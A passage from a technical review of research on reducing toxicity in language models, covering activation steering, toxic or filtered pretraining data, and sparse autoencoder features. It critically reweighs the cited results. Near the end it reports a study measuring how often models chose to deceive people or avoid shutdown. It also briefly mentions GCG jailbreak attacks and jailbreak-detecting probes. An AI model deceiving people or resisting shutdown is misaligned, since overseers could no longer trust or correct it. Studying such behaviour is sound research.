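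The table compares TIDE with two methods that learn a steering direction from toxic and non-toxic text. GPT-2 large generated three continuations for each of 1,199 challenge prompts.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 32.1% | 6.6 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.7 |
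| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

TIDE's design nearly guarantees the 0.3%, because it keeps searching until the same classifier scores the continuation below 0.5. The average toxicity score is a fairer comparison, and DeStein's was lower than TIDE's, though its perplexity was higher. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored the results with Detoxify, TIDE still had lower toxicity than competing methods at a similar perplexity.

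TIDE's main disadvantage is that it must search again for every prompt, which takes up to about nine seconds for a 20-token continuation. With the setting for Llama-3.1-8B, three rounds require 51 trial continuations. Steering with a learned direction takes one addition per token and can respond to text that the model has already begun to write.

### Removing toxicity or disturbing the model

A large enough change to a model's vectors turns its output into gibberish, which toxicity classifiers usually score as nontoxic. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the steering direction is related to toxicity. One check is to steer with a random vector of the same length. Another is to reverse the original steering vector, which should make the text more toxic.

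*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failed check. Here "toxic" has its biological sense. The researchers fine-tuned ProGen2, a transformer that writes amino acid sequences, on proteins from four animal groups, including arachnids and gastropods. A classifier predicted that 10–65% of the fine-tuned model's proteins were toxins. The researchers then calculated the difference-of-means vector for toxicity and either added it to the activations in every layer or erased their component along it.

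Adding the toxic direction and erasing it both greatly reduced the number of toxins, though adding it should have produced more. Both changes also made the proteins less similar to natural ones and less likely to fold properly. Adding and erasing had opposite effects only in the last two layers. Linear probes could still detect toxicity well in the model's activations, so a direction that separates the two classes accurately may be useless for steering.

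A method that works on the model's output scores did better. For each possible next amino acid, Fernández Burda and colleagues replaced the score with

z + α(z − z_toxic)

where z_toxic comes from a copy of the model with further training on toxins. This is similar to DExperts. It lowered the share of toxins by 8 to 30 percentage points and mostly preserved the proteins' quality, although predicted folding got clearly worse in one of the four groups and slightly worse in another.

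The result may not apply to insults. A toxin depends on a long and fairly exact sequence, so almost any disturbance can destroy it, whereas a single swearword can make a sentence toxic. Veiled hate is more like a toxin, because it needs a whole coherent sentence.

Some evidence suggests that steering directions in language models carry the intended meaning. Lee and colleagues produced toxic training examples for DPO by pushing GPT-2's activations towards their toxicity probe's direction, so at least one direction can increase toxicity as well as reduce it. Dixon and colleagues used AcT to make Gemma-2-2B write about everyday subjects such as clouds and football. The share of outputs about the chosen subject rose from 2% to 71%, which random damage to the model could not achieve, although perplexity on Wikipedia text nearly tripled.

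In other results, steering does seem to damage the text. In *CausalDetox*, steering 18 heads of Mistral-7B at α = 5 lowered toxicity to 0.05 but raised perplexity to 72, and a language model rated the text's fluency at only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 2. At α = 2, toxicity was 0.29 and fluency was 1.8.

The main comparisons for DSAS, GAPS and *CausalDetox* don't include a random vector as a control. AurA passed a similar control that used random neurons, but the newer methods need their own because they change the activations differently.

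Another problem with DSAS and GAPS is that their main measures of damage use Wikipedia text and exam questions. The gate should stay nearly closed on such text, so these measures show that steering spares harmless text but not that the model writes well when the gate is open. A better gate also allows a larger α within the same limits, which disturbs the model more in toxic contexts. The perplexity of the steered continuations would be more informative. Dixon and colleagues report it for steering without a gate, where it rose by only 1–2% for AcT and LinEAS on Gemma.

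Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as the unwanted subject, to avoid printing offensive text, and refusals as the target. Without a gate, CAA turned the opening of a fairy tale into a passage about computer code. With the gate, the fairy tale continued normally even at twice the strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, CAA with the gate produced a sentence about the monkey living in a text file, while ITI and LinEAS with the gate replaced the bananas with cheese and other fruit. All three methods removed the unwanted subject, but none produced the intended refusal.

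### Effects that vary between inputs and models

The average effect of steering can hide large differences between prompts. Dixon and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found that steering vectors are very sensitive to a prompt's exact tokens, even when the prompt resembles the training examples. A vector that works on a few hundred test prompts may therefore fail on the next one.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes representations in which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect on a concept. The paper introduces a score for ITI that identifies these cases. Using the same scores unchanged to correct AcT also made AcT more effective, which suggests that the reversal comes from the model's representations and not from a particular steering method. Such reversals would also make ITI's usual way of choosing heads by probe accuracy less reliable,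 since a probe can be accurate even when steering along its direction has the opposite effect.

Settings don't transfer well between models either. In *CausalDetox*, doubling the steering strength on 72 heads reduced LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity from 0.32 to 0.01 but left the text badly broken. In Qwen-7B, the same change raised toxicity slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. Anyone who wants to steer a new model has to search for the right layers, heads and strength again.

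### Prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is most attractive when there are too few examples for fine-tuning, as with the 32 toxic sentences that DSAS uses. Its advantage is less clear with more data. In GPT-2 large, steering by matching the averages and covariances of activations worked only as well as further training on non-toxic text. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with DPO reduced toxicity more than subtracting any of their toxic vectors did at a similar perplexity.

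Fine-tuning and steering can also work together. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 36 of LLaMA's heads to increase their PNS scores, which should concentrate the information about toxicity in those heads. Fine-tuning alone lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.231, steering alone lowered it to 0.183, and the combination lowered it to 0.169 without raising perplexity. By these figures, steering contributes far more than fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures most of the benefit.

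Prompting is the easiest alternative to steering, but the main comparisons for DSAS, GAPS and *CausalDetox* leave it out. The most useful evidence on how the two compare comes from AurA, which reduced toxicity far more than polite instructions did in Falcon-7B-instruct. That model dates from 2023, and nearly all the steering experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters. Larger and newer models follow instructions much better, so prompting would probably compare more favorably with steering in those models.

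## Adding toxic text to pretraining to make toxicity easier to remove

Steering does the least damage when the direction for toxicity overlaps little with the directions for other features. Li and colleagues tried to give a model such a direction by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to its pretraining data. Without intervention, the model wrote more toxic text, but steering and DPO reduced its toxicity further than they did in a model trained on clean data. This goes against the usual practice of filtering toxic text out before training. The idea came partly from Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses GPT-2's toxic vectors instead of removing them. If later training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to make that knowledge easy to find.

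### How far 12 features can avoid one another

A feature's entanglement is its largest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature. When N features share a space of M dimensions and N is larger than M, a result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest entanglement:

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For 12 features in four dimensions, the Welch bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues also use 0.43 as a minimum for the average entanglement, although the bound applies to the maximum. Real vectors can't reach 0.43 here, because no arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has a maximum below 0.5.

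One feature can still have much lower entanglement if others have more. For example, three lines in a plane at 60 degrees to one another each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to 30 degrees apart, with the third 75 degrees from both, the third line's entanglement drops to 0.26, while that of the other two rises to 0.87.

To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers whose vectors had only four entries. The training text came from three random generators, each with four distinct sequences, which made 12 features. They varied how scarce one generator's text was and trained ten models at each level. That generator's features were the most entangled when its text was scarcest. Their entanglement dropped sharply as the amount of text increased, approaching the other features' level of about 0.8.

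By analogy, toxicity may be badly entangled with other features in a model trained only on filtered web text, where it is rare. But the toy experiment shows only that more data on a rare feature makes it as easy to isolate as an ordinary feature, not easier.

### OLMo-1B and 4chan

The main experiment used OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus 4chan posts in proportions from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. For each mixture, they trained two models with different random seeds.

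The C4 text was kept fixed, so a loss of clean data can't explain the results. But the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens. The experiment also lacked a control with harmless forum posts, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from toxicity and how much from informal conversation.

Li and colleagues then trained a linear probe on every attention head to classify 8,960 *ToxiGen* statements. The probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, by about 0.9 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of highly accurate heads also grew, which matters more for ITI than the average does because ITI steers only the most accurate heads.

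Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity had become less entangled, but they didn't measure entanglement in OLMo-1B. A probe can become more accurate while its direction still overlaps with those of other features. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) offers some indirect support for their conclusion, finding that concepts become steerable at different points in pretraining, as they become easier to separate linearly.

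For the steering tests, Li and colleagues applied ITI to 30 attention heads at three strengths, had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from *ToxiGen* and *RealToxicityPrompts*, and scored the continuations with Perspective. Without steering, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text up to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The models' ability to classify toxic statements when asked kept improving beyond 10%, so the model that recognised toxicity best was not the least toxic after steering.

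### Comparing models at the same loss

The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
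| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the 10% model but also raised perplexity from about 14 to 25. The same setting did less damage to the clean model, so comparing the two at equal strength is misleading.

A fairer comparison is between the 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). The 10% model is far less toxic on *ToxiGen* (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.28 against 13.33). Interpolating between the clean model's settings gives a *RealToxicityPrompts* score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two models are practically level on that test. With weak steering, the 10% model has a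 loss of 2.65 and is less toxic on both tests than the clean model would be at that loss, when it would score about 34.5 on *ToxiGen* and 24 on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

The gap may be larger on *ToxiGen* partly because Li and colleagues trained their head probes on *ToxiGen* statements. If they also took the steering directions from those probes, the directions would suit *ToxiGen* best.

They write that the 10% model with weak steering beats all baselines at detoxification and has the lowest loss. This is true of four methods they applied to clean or labelled data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and two ways of attaching toxicity labels to the pretraining text. But the clean model with steering should also count as a baseline, and that makes the claim false. The clean model has a lower score on *RealToxicityPrompts* with strong steering, and a lower loss with weak steering.

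The DPO results are stronger evidence for adding toxic pretraining data. After DPO on general preference data, the clean model scored 38.86 on *ToxiGen* and 29.67 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, while the 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02 at almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). The 10% model with DPO also did better than the clean model with medium steering, which scored 20.41 on *RealToxicityPrompts* at a loss of 2.72. With supervised fine-tuning, adding the 4chan text reduced toxicity much less, from 39.27 to 37.62 on *ToxiGen* and from 28.00 to 25.78 on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

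Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, and strong steering had damaged the 10% model more than the clean one, which could itself lower the attack's success rate.

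The main practical risk is that the unsteered 10% model is clearly more toxic than the clean one. A company that serves the model itself can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off. The evidence is also limited to one small model, toxic text from one forum, and scores from Perspective, which tends to miss veiled hate.

### Filtering out knowledge

Filtering pretraining data has worked best against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents without visibly harming the models' other abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added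 after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their result and the apparently contradictory one from Li and colleagues differ because one concerns knowledge and the other a tendency. Knowledge about pathogens is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model that never trains on them can't easily reconstruct it. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no such knowledge. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words, and filtering can't remove all of those.

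Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar difference. They removed medical tokens, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could have matched the largest filtered model's loss on medical text with only a 7,000th of the computation. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This result runs against Li and colleagues' argument, which implies that such a model would be hard to control on medical questions. Removing whole documents instead of tokens worked worse, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

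Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because most words in toxic text also appear in the harmless text the model was trained on. Their filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so filtering made it harder to draw distinctions within the removed subject. A toxicity detector has to draw similar distinctions, for example between a quoted slur and one aimed at the reader.

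Filtering knowledge out of training data also has limits. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins dropped, especially in larger models, but about $80 of computing time restored it. An attacker would still need the relevant data, and O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining it to be the main obstacle for dangerous biology.

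### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject matter of harmful text without keeping the text itself. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after safety training and then further fine-tuning on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
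| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text explains why the original is harmful, for example through a conversation between a parent and child about a photograph of a lynching. The second row supports Li and colleagues' view that a model needs some exposure to harmful material, but the later rows suggest that this material doesn't have to be raw abuse. However, the experiment measured harmfulness and didn't include a model trained with extra toxic text.

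*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the rewritten text and refusals were added to the training data. Models trained only on safe text were again the least safe. Adding the material from the start made safe and harmful text easiest to separate with a linear probe, especially when a special marker flagged the harmful passages. But under ordinary text generation, the safest models were usually those trained on the material only after 20% or 60% of pretraining, so, as with 4chan, the clearest representation of harm didn't produce the best behaviour.

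The text a model sees at the end of pretraining may matter most. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of a one-billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. The safety text reduced the drop only when it came last. The 4chan results were similar in that the pretraining data made little difference after supervised fine-tuning but a large difference after DPO.

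### Where the findings conflict

None of this contradicts filtering for dangerous knowledge, but on toxicity *IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Li and colleagues. It uses 10,000 toxic reference examples to estimate which training tokens contribute most to toxic output, then suppresses their influence during training. The resulting models reportedly have no toxic representations in any layer and remain fluent. If Li and colleagues are right, these models should be poor at recognising toxic text and hard to steer away from it, though they may seldom need steering. A direct test would give both kinds of model the same DPO training, then fine-tune both on a little toxic text and compare how quickly they start producing toxic text.

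Filters also have drawbacks that a toxicity score doesn't measure. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and tests the filtering methods they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but left groups that are vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented in the data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) finds that large enough models, trained for long enough, predict text better when trained on unfiltered web pages than on any of five filtered versions. It studies filters for quality and language rather than toxicity, so the result weakens one reason for filtering but doesn't show that toxic text is useful.

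As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment in a larger model. The closest test is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used models with 6.9 billion parameters and studied stories about AI instead of toxic text. It measured how often a model, asked to act as an AI assistant, chose options such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered data did so in 45% of cases. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

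After identical post-training, however, the model with the added bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' work as a possible explanation. This result is tentative, because each condition had only one training run and some ways of adding the bad examples later in pretraining left the model worse even after post-training. Good examples worked much better than bad ones. A model trained on stories of AI behaving well chose the bad option in only 9% of cases, both before post-training and after it with a prompt asking for good behaviour. After post-training and with the same prompt, the unfiltered model chose it in 34% of cases.

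It is also unclear whether 10% toxic data would be the right share for a larger model. Li and colleagues' largest mixture contained less than six billion tokens of 4chan text, whereas 10% of a four-trillion-token training run would be 400 billion. If what matters is the number of toxic tokens, a much smaller share might be enough. Lu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since the protection from their 500 million tokens of safety text nearly vanished when they introduced it after a model had already trained on about four trillion tokens.

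## Sparse autoencoder features for toxicity

A toxicity probe combines everything that separates toxic from clean text into one direction, which can mix together swearing, threats and quirks of the training comments. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks a model's vectors into thousands of narrower features without labels, and researchers pick out the few that respond to toxic text. Subtracting such features has made small models much less toxic, and a handful of them can detect toxic English text well. However, SAE features have mostly been no more accurate than linear probes at detection, so the reason to use them as detectors is largely what people can learn by inspecting them.

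### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a model's vector x into a long list of feature activations h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training minimises a loss that *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives as

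L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Suppose an SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly by giving the first two features activations of 3 and 4, or by giving the third an activation of 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. If the vectors of insults often lie along (0.6, 0.8), having a feature for insults reduces the penalty.

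Some SAEs keep only the k largest activations instead of using a sparsity penalty. *Less is Enough* (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on about 711,000 user queries, kept 20 features active per input, and included toxicity detection among its tests.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes. Each row of the encoder works like a probe's weight vector, but nobody has specified what it should detect. To find out what a feature detects, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

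To find toxic features, one can compare how often each feature fires on toxic and on clean text. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models, scores every feature by

Δ = share of toxic texts in which it fires − share of clean texts in which it fires

A feature that fires in 1,600 of 2,000 toxic texts and 100 of 2,000 clean ones scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A feature for commas fires about equally often in both and scores close to zero.

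### Steering GPT-2 and Gemma

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used a quicker method to choose features for steering. They ran a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through existing SAEs and kept the features that fired most strongly or on the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer. They acknowledge that this method may miss features for toxicity that depends on context.

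Their main method subtracts a feature's direction d from the residual stream:

x ← x − s × a_max × d

Here a_max is the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and the strength s ranges from 0.5 to 2.5. Constant steering makes this change at every token. Two conditional versions use the feature as a detector, much like the gates in other steering methods. Per-input steering changes every token's vector if the feature fires anywhere in the text, while per-token steering changes only the vectors of tokens on which it fires. If the feature fires only on "idiot" in "Only an idiot would believe that", per-input steering changes the vectors for the whole sentence, and per-token steering changes only the one for "idiot".

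GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B continued the 1,199 challenge prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Detoxify scored the continuations. In GPT-2, constant steering at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5, and steering at layer 10 had a smaller effect. But GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the near-zero scores are poor evidence of detoxification.

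The choice of a_max may explain some of the damage. Goyal and colleagues used the maximum activation because the features are inactive more than 99% of the time, which makes their average activation too small to be useful for steering. If a feature's maximum is 40, a strength of 2.5 subtracts 100 units of its direction at every token, including those where the feature was inactive. The model has probably never processed anything like the resulting vectors.

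Steering worked much better on Gemma. At a strength of 2.5, its toxicity fell to 0.11, with similar results at layers 10 and 20, and its text stayed about as fluent as before. For a rough comparison, Yang and colleagues measured 0.488 for the untreated model with the same classifier and the same kind of prompt set. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or its different type of SAE could explain why it stayed fluent under steering.

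Conditional steering largely preserved GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity. Per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering, possibly because it acts only on tokens that already activate the feature and so leaves most of the vectors the model uses to predict the next word unchanged. In Gemma, both conditional versions worked nearly as well as constant steering. Per-input steering was the better of the two at layer 10 and per-token steering at layer 20, where per-input steering at full strength also made noticeably more of the text incoherent.

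Setting a toxic feature's activation to zero lowered toxicity by only about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, less than DPO did in either model.

Scores on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, even with constant steering at full strength. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma, each on a single benchmark. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models kept their knowledge. But at this strength almost everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent, so the benchmarks evidently miss serious damage. A model as small as GPT-2 also scores close to chance on several of them, so its scores had little room to fall.

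At strengths of 1.5 and above, constant steering in Gemma beat DPO, ProFS, fine-tuning, prompting and another steering method. The comparison favours SAE steering in three ways. Goyal and colleagues report results for the feature that worked best in each layer rather than one chosen in advance. They also used swearwords to choose features, and Detoxify is especially sensitive to swearwords. Finally, prompting was a weak baseline because Gemma-2-2B is a base model not trained to follow instructions.

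The instruction-tuned version, Gemma-IT, is closer to the chatbots people use. Its toxicity was 0.31 without steering. Depending on the strength, constant steering lowered it by 0.03 to 0.13 at layer 10 and by 0.06 to 0.19 at layer 20, to 0.12 at best. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so these reductions suggest that developers can reuse an SAE after instruction tuning. With per-token steering, Gemma-IT could still explain the history of a swearword or why slurs cause harm, though it censored or garbled some of the words.

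Steering was less effective with a larger SAE. Gemma's toxicity was on average 0.062 higher with 65,000 features than with 16,000. The likely cause is feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger one. If "insults" splits into "insults about intelligence" and "insults about appearance", subtracting either one leaves the other in place. Steering with the sum of all the toxic features in the layer reduced the gap to 0.01. But the sum is again a single broad direction, which loses some of the precision SAEs are supposed to offer.

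### A classifier made from a few features

The Qwen team used toxic features to detect toxic text, with no further training. They took the features with the highest Δ in a layer and flagged a text if any of them fired on any token. A moderator can therefore see which feature and which word caused each flag.

The tests ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on a public toxicity corpus covering 13 languages. In each language, about 4,000 texts were used to choose the features and 1,000 to test them, half of them toxic. For English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 above 0.90. Using 10% of the texts to choose features preserved about 99% of the average performance across languages.

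Using ten features instead of one or two helped little. Each extra feature can catch more toxic texts, but it also adds false alarms. If ten features each fire independently in 3% of clean texts, the rule flags 26% of clean texts.

Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, so an F1 of 0.90 is less impressive than it may sound. If the rule has 90% precision and recall on such a set, half of its flags would be wrong on a forum where one comment in ten is toxic.

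The rule's simplicity probably also reduces its accuracy somewhat. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on all the SAE features of nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using texts from the same corpus. F1 on English texts could exceed 0.99. The models and test splits differ, but the gap suggests that weighting many features works better than checking whether any one of a few features is active.

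### Transfer from English

In *Qwen-Scope*, toxicity features chosen with English texts worked well for several European languages, including Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly for Amharic. If all languages shared one representation of toxicity, these features should work in all of them. The features transferred better and more consistently in the larger model. Combining the best feature from each of several layers tended to help most in the languages where a feature from a single layer worked poorly.

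The Qwen team also chose features separately for each language and compared the lists. European languages had the most features in common, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. This is consistent with a mix of language-specific features and shared features that depend less on the spelling of particular words.

Gallifant and colleagues found a similar mixture in Gemma. In other languages, classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15–20% lower than classifiers trained on those languages, although they still reached 0.888 on Russian with the base model and 0.903 with the instruction-tuned one. The researchers also compared the 20 most useful features for each language, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Overlap with English was often between 0.06 and 0.26, or about two to eight shared features out of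 20. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 16,000 features would almost never share any.

Part of the representation of toxicity seems to be shared across languages, but most of the top features are not. Similar vocabulary could explain some of the sharing between European languages, and a model's weaker ability in Amharic could explain some of the failure there. Features chosen in English are a reasonable starting point for moderating French text, but they need testing on local examples before use in Amharic.

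### Comparisons with linear probes

The Qwen team didn't test a linear probe on the same activations. Gallifant and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with such a probe for toxicity. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and clean text, on the multilingual corpus.

| Model and layer | SAE features | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
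| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that SAE features are superior, but these scores are practically equal. The SAE classifier also had an advantage because it combined features from every token, while the probe used only the last token's vector. In transfer between languages, SAE features produced the highest individual scores, but their results varied more than the probe's, partly because they transferred poorly from German to Chinese.

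The most discouraging results for SAEs come from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained detectors of harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B-IT and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. They expected SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with only a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns. But an ordinary linear probe reached a ROC-AUC of 99.9% on the new prompts, while the best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training data well. They also tried k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use only the k best features (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). With about 20 features, these fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new prompts.

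The SAE causes part of the problem by discarding information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt vectors x̂ instead of the originals, its ROC-AUC on new prompts fell by about five points. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap between SAE features and the ordinary probe. Harmful intent may also be too vague a concept to correspond to a few features. Toxicity is often more concrete, since one swearword can be enough to make a text toxic. This may be why SAE features did relatively better in Gallifant and colleagues' tests.

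The probe's 99.9% probably reflects both its quality and an easy test. Linear probes missed many reworded harmful requests in the experiments by Karne and by Mishra and colleagues. SAE features, however, did worse than the probe even on this test.

A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. SAE probes occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent improvement. They did better when they could use features from all tokens of a text, but Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, two of the researchers, report that a probe with an attention mechanism removed most of that advantage. Anthropic researchers were slightly more positive in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They found that SAE features could compete with raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons,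 but warned that the features add considerable complexity.

For steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Their benchmark covers many concepts, so it doesn't directly contradict the result for toxicity, but it strengthens the suspicion that prompting would have done better in Goyal and colleagues' comparison if they had used an instruction-tuned model. *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, so the question is still in dispute.

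### Side effects of a single feature

SAE steering is appealing because changing one narrow feature should leave everything else unchanged. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the last token's vector in many texts and measured stability and side effects. Stability is the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the effect on the model's output scores in one text and the average effect over all texts. Side effects are the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

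Duan then predicted which features would be "clean" (stable, with few side effects) from properties that can be calculated without steering, and tested the predictions on new texts.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy features | Side effects, clean and messy features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.45 |
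| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.28 |

In the two larger models, stability was only about 0.2 even for features predicted to be clean, so the effect of adding a feature in one text is a poor guide to its effect in another. Prediction helped with stability in the two small models and with side effects in GPT-2, Llama and, very slightly, Gemma. The best predictor in GPT-2 was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its nearest neighbours, which is similar to the entanglement that Li and colleagues discuss. In Llama, the best predictor of side effects was how strongly the feature's direction directly affected the output scores.

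Duan sampled features without regard to toxicity and ran most tests at a single small steering strength, so the results don't apply directly to Goyal and colleagues' features. The results do show that a convincing description of a feature doesn't guarantee that steering with it will have a predictable effect.

### What inspection can add

Even if SAE features were only as accurate as a linear probe, they would still be worth using if people could learn something from them. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final detectors, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. A similar check might show whether a toxicity detector has learned to recognise insults or only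 the website that the comments came from.

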